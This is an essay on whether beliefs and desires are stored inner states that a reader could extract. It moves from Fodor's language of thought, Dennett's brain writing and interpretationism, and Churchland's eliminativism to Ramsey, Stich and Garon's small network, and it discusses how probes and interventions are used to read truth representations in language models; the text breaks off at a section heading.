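# Whether beliefs and desires are stored inner states that a reader could extract

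## What it would mean for a belief to be stored and for someone to read it

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. People also talk about beliefs and desires as things they keep, as when they say that someone has held a belief for forty years, buried a wish, or got rid of an opinion. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether this talk refers to separate items in the head, and the psychologist Nick Chater has denied that the mind keeps any such items beneath the surface. The dispute now has practical relevance because researchers train programs to infer from a brain scan what a person has in mind, or to infer from the numbers inside a language model (a program trained to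 predict text) whether the model treats a sentence as true.

### Beliefs, desires and what they are about

A *proposition* is what a sentence expresses; "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A *propositional attitude* is a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form for reporting such a state as "S A that P". If Ahmed hopes that there is intelligent life around Alpha Centauri, then S is Ahmed, A is his hoping, and P is what he hopes for. Someone else may doubt or fear the same thing. To read a mind fully, one would therefore have to identify both the attitude and the proposition. A scanner that found the words "it will rain" in a person's head would not show whether that person believed it, dreaded it or was only imagining it.

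To believe that P is, roughly, to take P to be the case, and to desire that P is to want it to be the case. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit* and usually explain it with a story that Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. As Thompson (1998) retells it in *Intention*, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list in that it is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list in that a mismatch leaves it unsatisfied but not mistaken.

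A reader of minds would need a more exact test than this to sort the states it finds. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed one in 1994. A belief that P tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that P is false, whereas a desire that P tends to survive and to push the person towards making P true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that a driver on a hot road can see what looks like a puddle and have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could amend the test to require that the driver accept what she seems to see, but accepting it is believing it, so the test would rely on the notion it was meant to explain. The objection seems to me unanswerable if the test is meant as a definition.

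The objection rules out direction of fit as a definition, but how a state changes in response to contrary evidence is still one of the first things to check.

Beliefs also differ in whether they are in use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is *occurrent* when the thought comes to mind and *standing* the rest of the time. The same distinction applies to desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes someone who wants for months to propose to a partner without always being conscious of it. A *tacit* belief is one the person has never considered. Most people believe that there are fewer than 11 planets, fewer than 12, and so on, and it seems unlikely that they store each of these beliefs separately. The usual reply is that people store the belief that there are 8 planets and quickly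 derive the rest when they need it. Quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what they could merely work out.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini write that the distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs presupposes that beliefs can be stored, which seems too strong. It can be true of a sleeping woman that she runs a six-minute mile, though no six-minute mile is stored in her body. Lasting features of her muscles, lungs and nerves together make it true. Harry's opinion of ties might likewise depend on many lasting features together, or it might be stored as a separate item, like a note in a drawer.

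### Existence, storage and extraction

Someone who says a belief is "in there" could mean any of three things. The *existence* claim is that there is a fact about what the person believes. The *storage* claim is that this fact consists in the person having a separate inner item with the belief's content. The *extraction* claim is that an outside reader could recover that content from the item. The extraction claim depends on the storage claim, but a person could have a belief without storing it as a separate item, and a stored item might be impossible for an outsider to read.

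Two devices that multiply whole numbers from 1 to 99 show why. One has a table of 9,801 rows, such as "12 × 13 = 156", and a mechanism that finds the row matching the question and outputs the answer. The other is a circuit that has no table and calculates in binary. To multiply 12 by 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, it shifts the digits of 12 to get 12 × 8, 12 × 4 and 12 × 1, then adds 96, 48 and 12 to get 156. The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in 1982 how a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, compares Dennett's calculator with one that uses a lookup table.

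Both devices' answers to 12 × 13 are fixed before anyone asks, but the devices differ in what an engineer can remove. If the engineer deletes the table's row for 12 × 13, the table fails on that problem alone; it still answers 13 × 12, which has its own row. If the engineer cuts the line in the circuit that brings in the 4 from the second number, 12 × 13 comes out as 108 and 7 × 6 as 14, while 12 × 8 stays at 96 because 8 contains no 4. No single cut changes only the answer to 12 × 13. Spitzer argues that the circuitry still counts as a representation, a "tacit" one in Dennett's sense (not the sense of "tacit belief" above), because it carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of doing so. Perhaps it does count as one, but no part of it is about 12 and 13 in particular.

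The deletion test needs some care, because being able to add an exception for one answer doesn't prove that the device already had an entry for it. An engineer could add a part that detects the pair 12 and 13 and outputs 155. Only that answer would change, even though the device never had a row for it.

Now suppose someone encrypts the table and loses the key, but leaves the lookup mechanism working. The row is still there, and the device still loses that one answer if the row is erased, but an inspector who opens the memory finds gibberish. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, similarly argues that a database can count as explicit knowledge for the system that uses it even when outside observers have no access to it. Unencrypted items can also be hard to read. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a counter that tracks repetitions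 inside a program. The counter is a definite item, but nobody can interpret it without understanding the program around it.

The circuit, by contrast, has no row to find, although anyone with its wiring diagram can predict that it will answer 156. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although its programmers wrote no such instruction and none can be quickly derived from what they did write. An observer can still predict the habit with confidence. A fact can hold without a matching object, as when a country lies on the equator although no line is painted on the ground there. But rival theories of belief disagree about whether a pattern like the program's could ever amount to a belief.

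In the multiplication example, each row answers one question and the circuit answers all of them. A stored belief would have to fall in between, available for many questions and inferences but separate from other beliefs. Budding describes a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised each sentence with its answer, or it might use one internal part for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. The two designs can behave identically until someone changes what is inside them. Altering a memorised pair changes one answer, while altering the part shared by the Eiffel Tower sentences changes all of their answers.

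### Weights, activations and probes

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its *weight*. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains or edits the network again. Activations last only while the network is processing a particular input. In the multiplying circuit, the wiring corresponds to the weights and the voltages to the activations. The figure 156 appears on the output lines only for a moment, so a reader who found it there would be wrong to conclude that the circuit had stored it all along.

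If a network had standing beliefs, they would therefore have to be in its weights, and an occurrent belief would be a pattern of activations. Nobody can simply look up a standing belief in the weights. Budding explains that the network spreads what it has learned over many weights, so individual weights generally do not correspond one-to-one to rules. The weights could still work more like rows or more like the circuit, and a network could contain some of each.

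Readers mostly begin with activations, and their usual instrument is a *probe*, which brain researchers call a *decoder*. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as a lightweight classifier, typically linear, that maps a model's internal states to some property of interest. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the network many sentences already labelled true or false and records the activations for each. A simple probe then computes

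$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where *h* is the list of recorded activations, *w* a list of weights belonging to the probe itself, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The researcher then tries the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

Brain decoding uses the same method, with measurements from many sites in the brain in place of *h*. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, ask when this counts as mind reading. They require that the decoder receive only neural data during the test, and that the subject not deliberately produce conventional symbols. The second condition excludes a paralysed patient who agrees with a doctor to count backwards for "yes" and picture a placid lake for "no", because the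 patient is using the scanner to send a message. Researchers may still use speech and labels to train the decoder.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the network uses that information. Suppose the multiplying circuit leaves 12 and 13 in its input register after it has finished. A probe could recover both numbers from the register, but overwriting them then would not change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this "leftover" information. Given the two inputs and enough examples, a more powerful probe might also learn to multiply them itself, and output 156 from a place where the circuit has not yet computed it.

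A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count in the activations belonging to the objects, but replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer, so researchers who relied on probes alone would have chosen the wrong layer.

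### Why interventions count for more

In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an internal state directly and observes what follows. Unlike a probe, this can show that the state affects the model's answer rather than merely correlating with it. Activations and answers may vary together because both depend on the input, but if the researcher holds the input fixed and alters only the activation, any change in the answer must come from the alteration. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that adopted interventions for this reason. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into component features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing equally large sets of random features or of features that only the probe relied on. The output stayed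 coherent, which makes it less likely that the removals had merely damaged the model.

An intervention may change a system's behaviour only because it damages the system. Cutting the power to a multiplying circuit stops it from answering 12 × 13, but the power supply does not contain the product. An intervention is therefore evidence about content only if it is selective, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes open questions about how selective, faithful and effective current methods are. Failed interventions are even harder to interpret. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear readout succeeded on the language model Gemma, but attempts to steer the model's behaviour through the same kind of internal state failed. The model may not use what the researchers read, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

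What the researcher changes also matters. Overwriting an activation alters one episode of processing, so it provides evidence about something like an occurrent belief. To test for a standing belief, a researcher would have to change the weights, ask the question again later and in different words, and check that the answers to unrelated questions hadn't changed.

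## 1949 to 1987: sentences in the head, dispositions and interpretation

### Belief as a disposition

Philosophers worked out the main theories of belief long before anyone could run such tests. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that when people describe someone's mind, they mostly describe what that person is prone to do, not hidden events behind the behaviour. One of his examples was vanity. In Dennett's summary of Ryle (*Brainstorms*, 1981), a vain man tends to talk about himself, ignore criticism, avoid recalling his failures and daydream about his successes. Ryle called such a disposition "multi-track" because it shows itself in many ways.

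*Dispositionalism* extends the idea to belief. Someone who believes that it is raining will tend to say so when asked, to be surprised by a dry pavement and to plan the afternoon accordingly. On this view, believing that it is raining is just having enough of these tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

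Dennett explains Ryle's view with a bank customer who thinks his monthly statement records cash moving between labelled boxes in a vault. When his account is overdrawn, he starts theorising about anti-dollars. The overdraft is real, but no box contains it. Likewise, someone using a scanner might explain why a person tends to act as if it were raining without finding the belief as a separate item.

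Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1957 that no behaviour follows from one belief alone. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. A dispositionalist who includes those conditions in the definition of a belief is using belief and desire to define belief. This circularity seems to defeat any attempt to reduce beliefs one by one to outward behaviour. The dependence on other beliefs and desires also limits what an observer can infer. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or she may enjoy getting wet, and her next action will be open to competing explanations in the same way.

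David Lewis proposed a solution in 1972: define all the mental states together, by their causal relations to one another, to perception and to behaviour. This is a form of *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its causal role, not because of what it consists of. Other philosophers gave up the reduction and counted private reactions among the dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but says so only to himself. A scanner might pick up that silent remark, but it would be detecting one sign of the belief, as a thermometer detects one sign of flu.

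### The belief box

Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to revive the idea of inner sentences, thought that Ryle had left out the causes of behavior. Fodor held that if a man acts to please someone, his intention is literally one of the causes of his action. Many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century had denied this, holding that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson made the causal view dominant.

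Fodor proposed the *language of thought* in a 1975 book of that name. Fodor's *The Persistence of the Attitudes* (1987) states the theory as two claims. The first is about what an attitude is. For any organism *O* and any attitude *A* towards a proposition *P*, there is a relation *R* and a mental representation *M<sub>P</sub>*, which means that *P*, such that

$$O \text{ has } A \text{ towards } P \iff O \text{ bears } R \text{ to } M_P.$$

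In Fodor's view, to believe that it will rain is to have a symbol with that meaning "in your belief box", and to hope for rain is to have the same symbol in the hope box. Fodor took the box shorthand from Stephen Schiffer. The boxes stand for causal roles, not places in the brain, so a reader could not rely on a symbol's location to tell a belief from a hope.

Fodor's second claim is that thinking consists of such symbols causing one another. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", an occurrence (a *token*) of one symbol causes a token of the other. To explain why these physical causes would fit the symbols' meanings, Fodor argued that a machine can respond to the shape of a symbol, as a lock responds to the shape of a key, and that logicians had shown how far shape can stand in for meaning. Suppose a device finds any string of the form "X and Y" and writes down X. It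 reacts only to the shape and position of "and", but whenever the string it finds is true, the string it writes is also true.

Fodor illustrates what this explains with Sherlock Holmes, who recounts how he noticed a dummy bell-rope, a bed clamped to the floor and a ventilator, and came to suspect a snake. His account gives the causes of his conclusion and is also an argument that ought to convince Watson. Older theories, on which ideas call up other ideas by association, had no good explanation of why a thought so often supports the thoughts it causes. This is an impressive argument that symbols are active during reasoning, but it gives much less reason to think they are stored in Holmes's head while he sleeps.

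Fodor also argued from what people can think. Thought is *productive*, because people can think indefinitely many new things, such as that elephants despise bowling. Thought is also *systematic*, and *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs this part of the argument by analogy with language. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because sentences have parts that can change places. If thinking shows the same pattern, thoughts must have parts too.

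The alternative is a mind in which each thought is a separate state with nothing in common with the others, so that the state for "P and Q" would not contain the state for P. Such a mind would be very hard to read, as an example of Dennett's shows. A row of nine light bulbs has 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns, enough to signal any number from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, an observer who learns the system can read patterns he has never seen. If the numbers were assigned at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but an observer who had learned 400 of the patterns could only guess which of the remaining 112 numbers a new pattern stood for.

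### Sentences or maps

A representation can have parts that recombine without being a sentence. A map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, so maps are systematic. They are also productive. Several philosophers, including Lewis in 1994, have suggested that beliefs are more like maps than sentences.

Maps and sentences differ in how they update. Suppose a map shows an oasis 5 km north of a river and a mountain 15 km north of the river. Moving the mountain to 20 km also changes its distance from the oasis, from 10 km to 15. If a mind instead stores the three distances as separate sentences, changing the mountain's distance from the river leaves its distance from the oasis as it was, and the sentences contradict each other until inference repairs them. People seem to update many beliefs at once without effort, which favours maps. But they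 also hold inconsistent beliefs, which a single map cannot easily represent, and they can believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without having any idea how many, which is hard to draw.

In a sentence store, a reader who had cracked the code could look for the sentence about the mountain and the oasis and check whether it was there. A map has no separate item for that belief, so the reader would have to locate both symbols and measure. A surgeon editing the map also couldn't change that belief without changing at least one other belief about the mountain's position. How far an edit spreads is therefore a clue to the format, but only if the experimenter can tell an immediate change from one that quick inference produces a moment later.

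### Dennett's brain writing

Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) asked whether a scientist could read a person's beliefs from his brain. In its opening example, Sam, a respected art critic, praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are poor and be acting out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him into thinking they are good. If he is being loyal, he will never admit it, so nothing he says or does will settle the matter. On Dennett's reading, Elizabeth Anscombe had held that a person's beliefs are whatever makes sense of his life as a whole, which would leave no other evidence to consult. Most people still feel that there must be a fact about what Sam believes. A scientist might find it by matching Sam's brain states with the beliefs he openly holds, then using those matches to decipher the hidden one. Researchers who train probes take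 the same approach.

Dennett set six conditions that a genuine brain-writing theory would have to meet:

1. The code has a grammar, so that someone who has learned part of it can work out sentences not yet seen.
2. Differences in grammar correspond to physical differences in the brain.
3. Those physical differences are conspicuous enough for an instrument to detect.
4. The decoded sentences fit the person's life and evident opinions.
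5. Some mechanism in the brain reads the sentences and uses them to guide action.
6. The sentences are, for the most part, consistent with one another.

Dennett thought it quite likely that brains would fail the third condition, in which case the writing would be there but illegible. The fifth condition concerns what later became a problem with probes, which can detect information that the system doesn't use. Dennett cites work from 1969 on a neural code in the locust that carries accurate information about the position of its wings. When experimenters replaced the signal with a random one, the locust flew as well as before, so it apparently made no use of the information.

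Dennett concluded that a surgeon could wire in one belief only by wiring in many others with it. Suppose a surgeon who can write in the brain's code gives a man, Tom, the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, and he mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may catch himself and say that he has no brother, in which case the belief has not lasted. Or he may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland, in which case it is hard to say what he believes. In a footnote, Dennett reports Joan Straumanis's suggestion that Tom might unconsciously invent the other beliefs he needs, as an oyster coats a piece of grit.

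Dennett said that this does not refute brain writing. A man who learned of a lost brother from a letter might not know his brother's name either, but he would stop calling himself an only child, and he could say how he found out. The surgeon's sentence lacks those connections. Tom's case therefore counts against the idea that a stored sentence is a belief all by itself, but it leaves open whether beliefs with the right connections involve stored sentences.

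The computer scientist Marvin Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett replied that he could think of more than a thousand things he believed about salt alone, including that tweed coats are not made of it. If people store only a core of beliefs and derive the rest, as with the number of planets, they need a mechanism that has information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If that information is also stored as sentences, the mechanism needs a second mechanism to use them, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895. Someone who won't draw a conclusion until he has written down a rule permitting it will need another rule before he can apply that one. So at least some of what the brain "knows" must be built into how it works, not stored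 as sentences.

This argument seems sound to me, but it rules out only a mind made entirely of sentences. A mind could still contain stored sentences along with some machinery that isn't made of sentences.

Someone who could read every sentence stored in a brain might still miss the person's beliefs. Dennett remembered a line from Chekhov, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", but didn't count it among his beliefs, although he would have given that answer if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married. A person may also have beliefs without matching sentences. Someone watching a shell game can say at any moment which shell he thinks the pea is under, but it is implausible that his brain keeps writing and erasing sentences about it. Dennett found brain writing more credible for *judgments*, the definite thoughts that occur to people one at a time, than for standing beliefs. But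 suppose a scientist decodes Sam's dying thought and finds that it is that he fathered a great artist. Sam could still have been deceiving himself. Dennett then questions the intuition that prompted the search, that Sam must have had one belief or the other about his child's talent.

### The chess program

In *Brainstorms* Dennett also criticised Fodor's 1975 book for treating explicit symbols as the only kind of representation. That view has difficulty with tacit beliefs. People believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but they probably never worked this out and stored it. Dennett's better-known example is the chess program already mentioned. The programmer of a rival program told him, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," although it contained no explicit instruction to do so.

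Suppose the program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the open reaches more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring its queen out. To stop this, an engineer could give reachable squares less weight, but that would also change how the program moves its rooks and bishops.

Fodor replied in 1987 by narrowing his theory to what he called core cases, much as chemists say that water is H<sub>2</sub>O even though the Charles River also contains dirt. In the core cases, an attitude is an episode in a mental process, and Fodor kept his claim in full. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If the chess program ever consults a rule about queens, it must contain a symbol for that rule; otherwise, the rule can be a by-product of the wiring. The positions on the board must be explicit, however, because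 the program computes over them. Fodor added that his theory would be "simply false" if the contents of the thoughts that do the causing turned out not to be explicit.

The reply is a good one, and it is testable. An investigator should be able to find the program's record of where the queen stands, alter it and watch the moves change accordingly. But Fodor, the best-known defender of sentences in the head, did not claim that every standing belief is a stored sentence, although the image of a belief box suggests it. For beliefs that are not in use, he asked only for a *disposition* to produce the symbol, and he wrote that such beliefs play no causal role until they become occurrent. He suggested counting as someone's dispositional beliefs whatever follows from her occurrent ones by rules she accepts. That would credit anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic with believing many theorems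 she has never heard of, and Fodor was content to leave the boundary vague. If a scan of a sleeper's brain failed to find her opinion of plaid ties, that would not count against his theory.

### Interpretation in place of inner items

Dennett had a different account of what the programmer was doing. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics, as when predicting a diver's path to the water. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the parts will do their jobs, as when predicting that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Taking the *intentional stance* means working out what the system ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act rationally on that basis. If a neighbour boards up her windows, telephones relatives and buys tinned food, it is far easier to understand her behaviour by supposing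 that she believes a hurricane is coming than by applying the laws of physics.

Dennett's view, *interpretationism*, is that to have a belief is to behave in a way that the intentional stance predicts well. In *Brainstorms* he writes that someone believes snow is white if and only if that belief "can be predictively attributed" to them. He admits that this looks circular, and answers that rules for making the attributions would give it content. He also imagines a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's exactly, while Sally runs a different program that always produces the same output. Sally may be a poor model of how Mary thinks, but on Dennett's view all three believe the same things, so a reader who found different machinery in Sally would have learned nothing about her beliefs. Dennett later argued at length that the patterns in behavior picked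 out by the intentional stance are real.

Davidson reached a similar position through language. He imagined an interpreter who must understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language from only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings, a task he called *radical interpretation*. What the speaker says depends both on what his words mean and on what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. This is Chisholm's problem with meaning as a further unknown. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, and to look for the meanings and beliefs that best fit that assumption. On this view, to have beliefs is to be someone who could be successfully interpreted in this way.

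W. V. Quine had argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that the project has more than one solution. His linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit part", since one never appears without the other. The linguist cannot settle the question by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the speaker's word for "same" can also be translated differently to preserve either translation. Quine concluded that rival translations can fit all the evidence and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Davidson and Dennett accepted a version of this *indeterminacy* for beliefs. If describing Sam as loyal and describing him as blinded fit all his behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which he is.

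This is a more serious problem for a reader than an illegible code, because any label a decoder gave Sam's belief would be arbitrary. The argument assumes, however, that behaviour is the only evidence about belief. Fodor would expect the two Sams to differ physically, and Dennett agrees that brain writing would require them to. Finding a physical difference wouldn't settle the dispute immediately, since someone would still have to show that it was a difference in what Sam believed and not merely in what he told himself. But a difference that made Sam reason differently about other painters, for example, would be hard to dismiss.

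### Churchland's case that the theory is false

Paul Churchland thought that the everyday talk of beliefs and desires both sides were trying to save might not deserve saving. His *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that this talk, or *folk psychology*, is a theory, with laws of the same form as those of physics, except that they relate propositions instead of numbers. In physics, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Similarly, someone who wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p* and is able to bring about *q* will bring about *q*, unless something interferes. When a theory is false enough, scientists stop believing in the things it describes. Nobody now thinks that the heavens are a sphere that turns once a day, though people once thought they could see it turning. *Eliminativism* is the view that scientists will likewise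 conclude that beliefs and desires don't exist.

Churchland offers three kinds of evidence against folk psychology. First, it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity, memory or how a fielder catches a fly ball. It has particular trouble with learning in infants and animals, because creatures must themselves learn to store and manipulate propositions. Second, it has stagnated. People no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them, but they still explain each other much as Sophocles did. Third, its categories show no sign of fitting into the shared account of human beings emerging from physics, biology and neuroscience. Churchland concludes only that elimination is a serious possibility.

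In one of Churchland's scenarios, future scientists describe the brain's states as "solids" moving in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence that someone confidently accepts is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. If that is right, someone who translated the brain into English would record only the projections. Churchland also estimates that the cable of some 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500.

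The quickest reply to eliminativism is that it refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes that C. D. Broad made a similar objection in 1925, arguing that a materialism that denies mental states still requires misjudgments to exist. Paul Churchland answers with a parody he took from Patricia Churchland. A man in the seventeenth century denies that living things contain a vital spirit, and his opponent replies that if he were right he would be dead. The opponent assumes the theory in dispute, as does anyone who assumes that a sentence can have meaning only by expressing a belief.

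Functionalists have a better reply to the complaint about isolation. Dennett observes that clocks exist even though no description in physics picks out all and only clocks. A sundial and a digital watch, for example, have no physical feature in common that makes both of them show ten o'clock. Beliefs might also exist without a shared physical description. Churchland responds by imagining an alchemist who defends the spirit of mercury in the same way, redefining "ensouled by mercury" as a tendency to shine and to melt when heated. The alchemist's defence is absurd, so a theory must also be good at something to be worth keeping, however abstract it is.

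Fodor granted that common-sense psychology had not progressed since Jane Austen, but replied that critics should judge the science that had grown out of it. He thought that science was perhaps close to explaining how a physical process can be rational, a question that nobody can ask without supposing that some states have both meanings and causes. Churchland also calls people's success in predicting one another "remarkable". Most of the failures he lists, such as the failure to explain sleep, concern things that beliefs and desires were never meant to explain. They may make common-sense psychology incomplete, but they don't make it false.

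But because Fodor tied common sense to a theory of inner symbols, evidence about the brain could now count against it. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski set out some of that evidence at the end of the 1980s in *Neural Representation and Computation*. Neurons need about five milliseconds per step, so a person who recognises something in half a second has used about a hundred steps, far too few for a conventional program that works through symbols one at a time. Brains also seem to store information in the connections between the same neurons that process it, and damage tends to blur memories in general instead of deleting them one by one. If that is right, it is strong evidence against the view that the brain stores beliefs as separate sentences. It is evidence against the existence of beliefs only if believing requires such sentences, which Ryle, Davidson and Dennett all denied.

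## 1990: a network that holds sixteen propositions with no part for any one

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that everyday talk about beliefs requires something weaker than sentences in the head. They then trained a small network that seemed not to meet even this weaker requirement.

### What people assume about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the requirement that beliefs and desires be functionally separate, have meanings, and each be able to cause other attitudes and behaviour.

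Their example of separateness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. The story is easy to understand. It implies only that someone with the necessary background beliefs can gain or lose this one without changing the rest. It doesn't imply that the belief could exist alone, since someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could not acquire it.

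Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both there. People assume there is a fact about which desire moved her. It may have been only the wish to see her assistant, although the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. People make the same assumption about beliefs. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

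Henry's case requires only a memory that can lose single items, but Alice's also requires that one item can stay inactive while another causes her behavior.

People also generalise about beliefs by their content. For example, anyone who sees a dog nearby will typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. People who believe that dogs have fur should therefore form a class about which psychologists can discover regularities.

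Before such networks became popular, nearly all non-behaviourist psychological models of memory fitted these assumptions. In a "semantic network" of the kind Collins and Quillian proposed, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, and can check whether a particular memory search reached it. A mind could work like this without containing any sentences, so the argument applies to more than Fodor's theory.

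### Network A and Network B

Network A has 16 input units, one output unit and four *hidden* units between them. Ramsey and colleagues gave it sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, each coded as sixteen digits. Eight digits stand for the animal and eight for the feature, so "dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111. They trained the network by *back-propagation*, which compares the output with the right answer and reduces the error by slightly adjusting every weight and each unit's *bias*, a constant added to the unit's total. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

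The network needs hidden units to classify all sixteen propositions correctly. The code for "legs" (00111100) is the code for "scales" (00110000) with two more inputs switched on. Switching them on has to change the answer from false to true for dogs, and from true to false for fish. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs would move its total in the same direction both times, so it could not get both animals right. The hidden units have to combine information about the animal with information about the feature, and each one contributes to many answers.

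The training set included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales". The network correctly classified the first of these new propositions as true and the second as false. Cats and dogs matched on every feature that the training set gave for both, so the network had presumably come to process them similarly. Most people can likewise say that zebras don't wear overcoats, though they have never considered the question before.

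Ramsey and colleagues accepted that Network A had stored the information that dogs have fur, because it answered correctly. But they found no unit, weight or bias that represented that proposition in particular. They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the record of one proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

They trained Network B in the same way, but added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference concerned fish eggs. Indefinitely many other networks could also store the fact that dogs have fur, but they would share nothing that a modeller could describe in terms of units and weights. Those who believe that dogs have fur would then not form a natural class. A reader would also face a practical obstacle, because there would be no reason to expect a decoder fitted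 to Network A's hidden units to work on Network B's.

Network B came from a second round of training, not from adding one proposition to Network A. Two rounds that start from different random weights can end with different weights even if the training set is identical. So we can't tell from widespread differences between the two networks how either one records a single proposition.

### From the network to the claim that there are no beliefs

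Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They meant networks that spread information widely over their weights, whose hidden units stand for nothing recognisable, and that a modeller offers as an account of psychology itself. A network offered only as an account of the underlying hardware would not count, since a semantic network could run on almost any hardware. They gave no argument that human memory works this way. Someone who is certain that beliefs exist, they noted, can use the same conditional to reject *connectionism*, the approach that models the mind with such networks.

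Even if the network is right, the argument needs another step to conclude that beliefs don't exist, because people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets without concluding that they were unreal, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They relied on how deeply the items in the old theory differ from anything in the new one, and admitted that this is a judgment call.

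Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether a belief could be a pattern of activity in the network or a disposition to produce one. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. That pattern disappears as soon as the input changes, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The disposition to produce the pattern lasts as long as the weights do, so a critic could say that the disposition is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that all these dispositions rest on the same weights, so nobody could say that one had an effect on some occasion while another did not.

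Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if Network A turned out to hold its propositions in a hidden but separable form. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to erase it cleanly. The three philosophers thought it was up to critics to show that Network A was likely to work this way.

### Three facts in four weights

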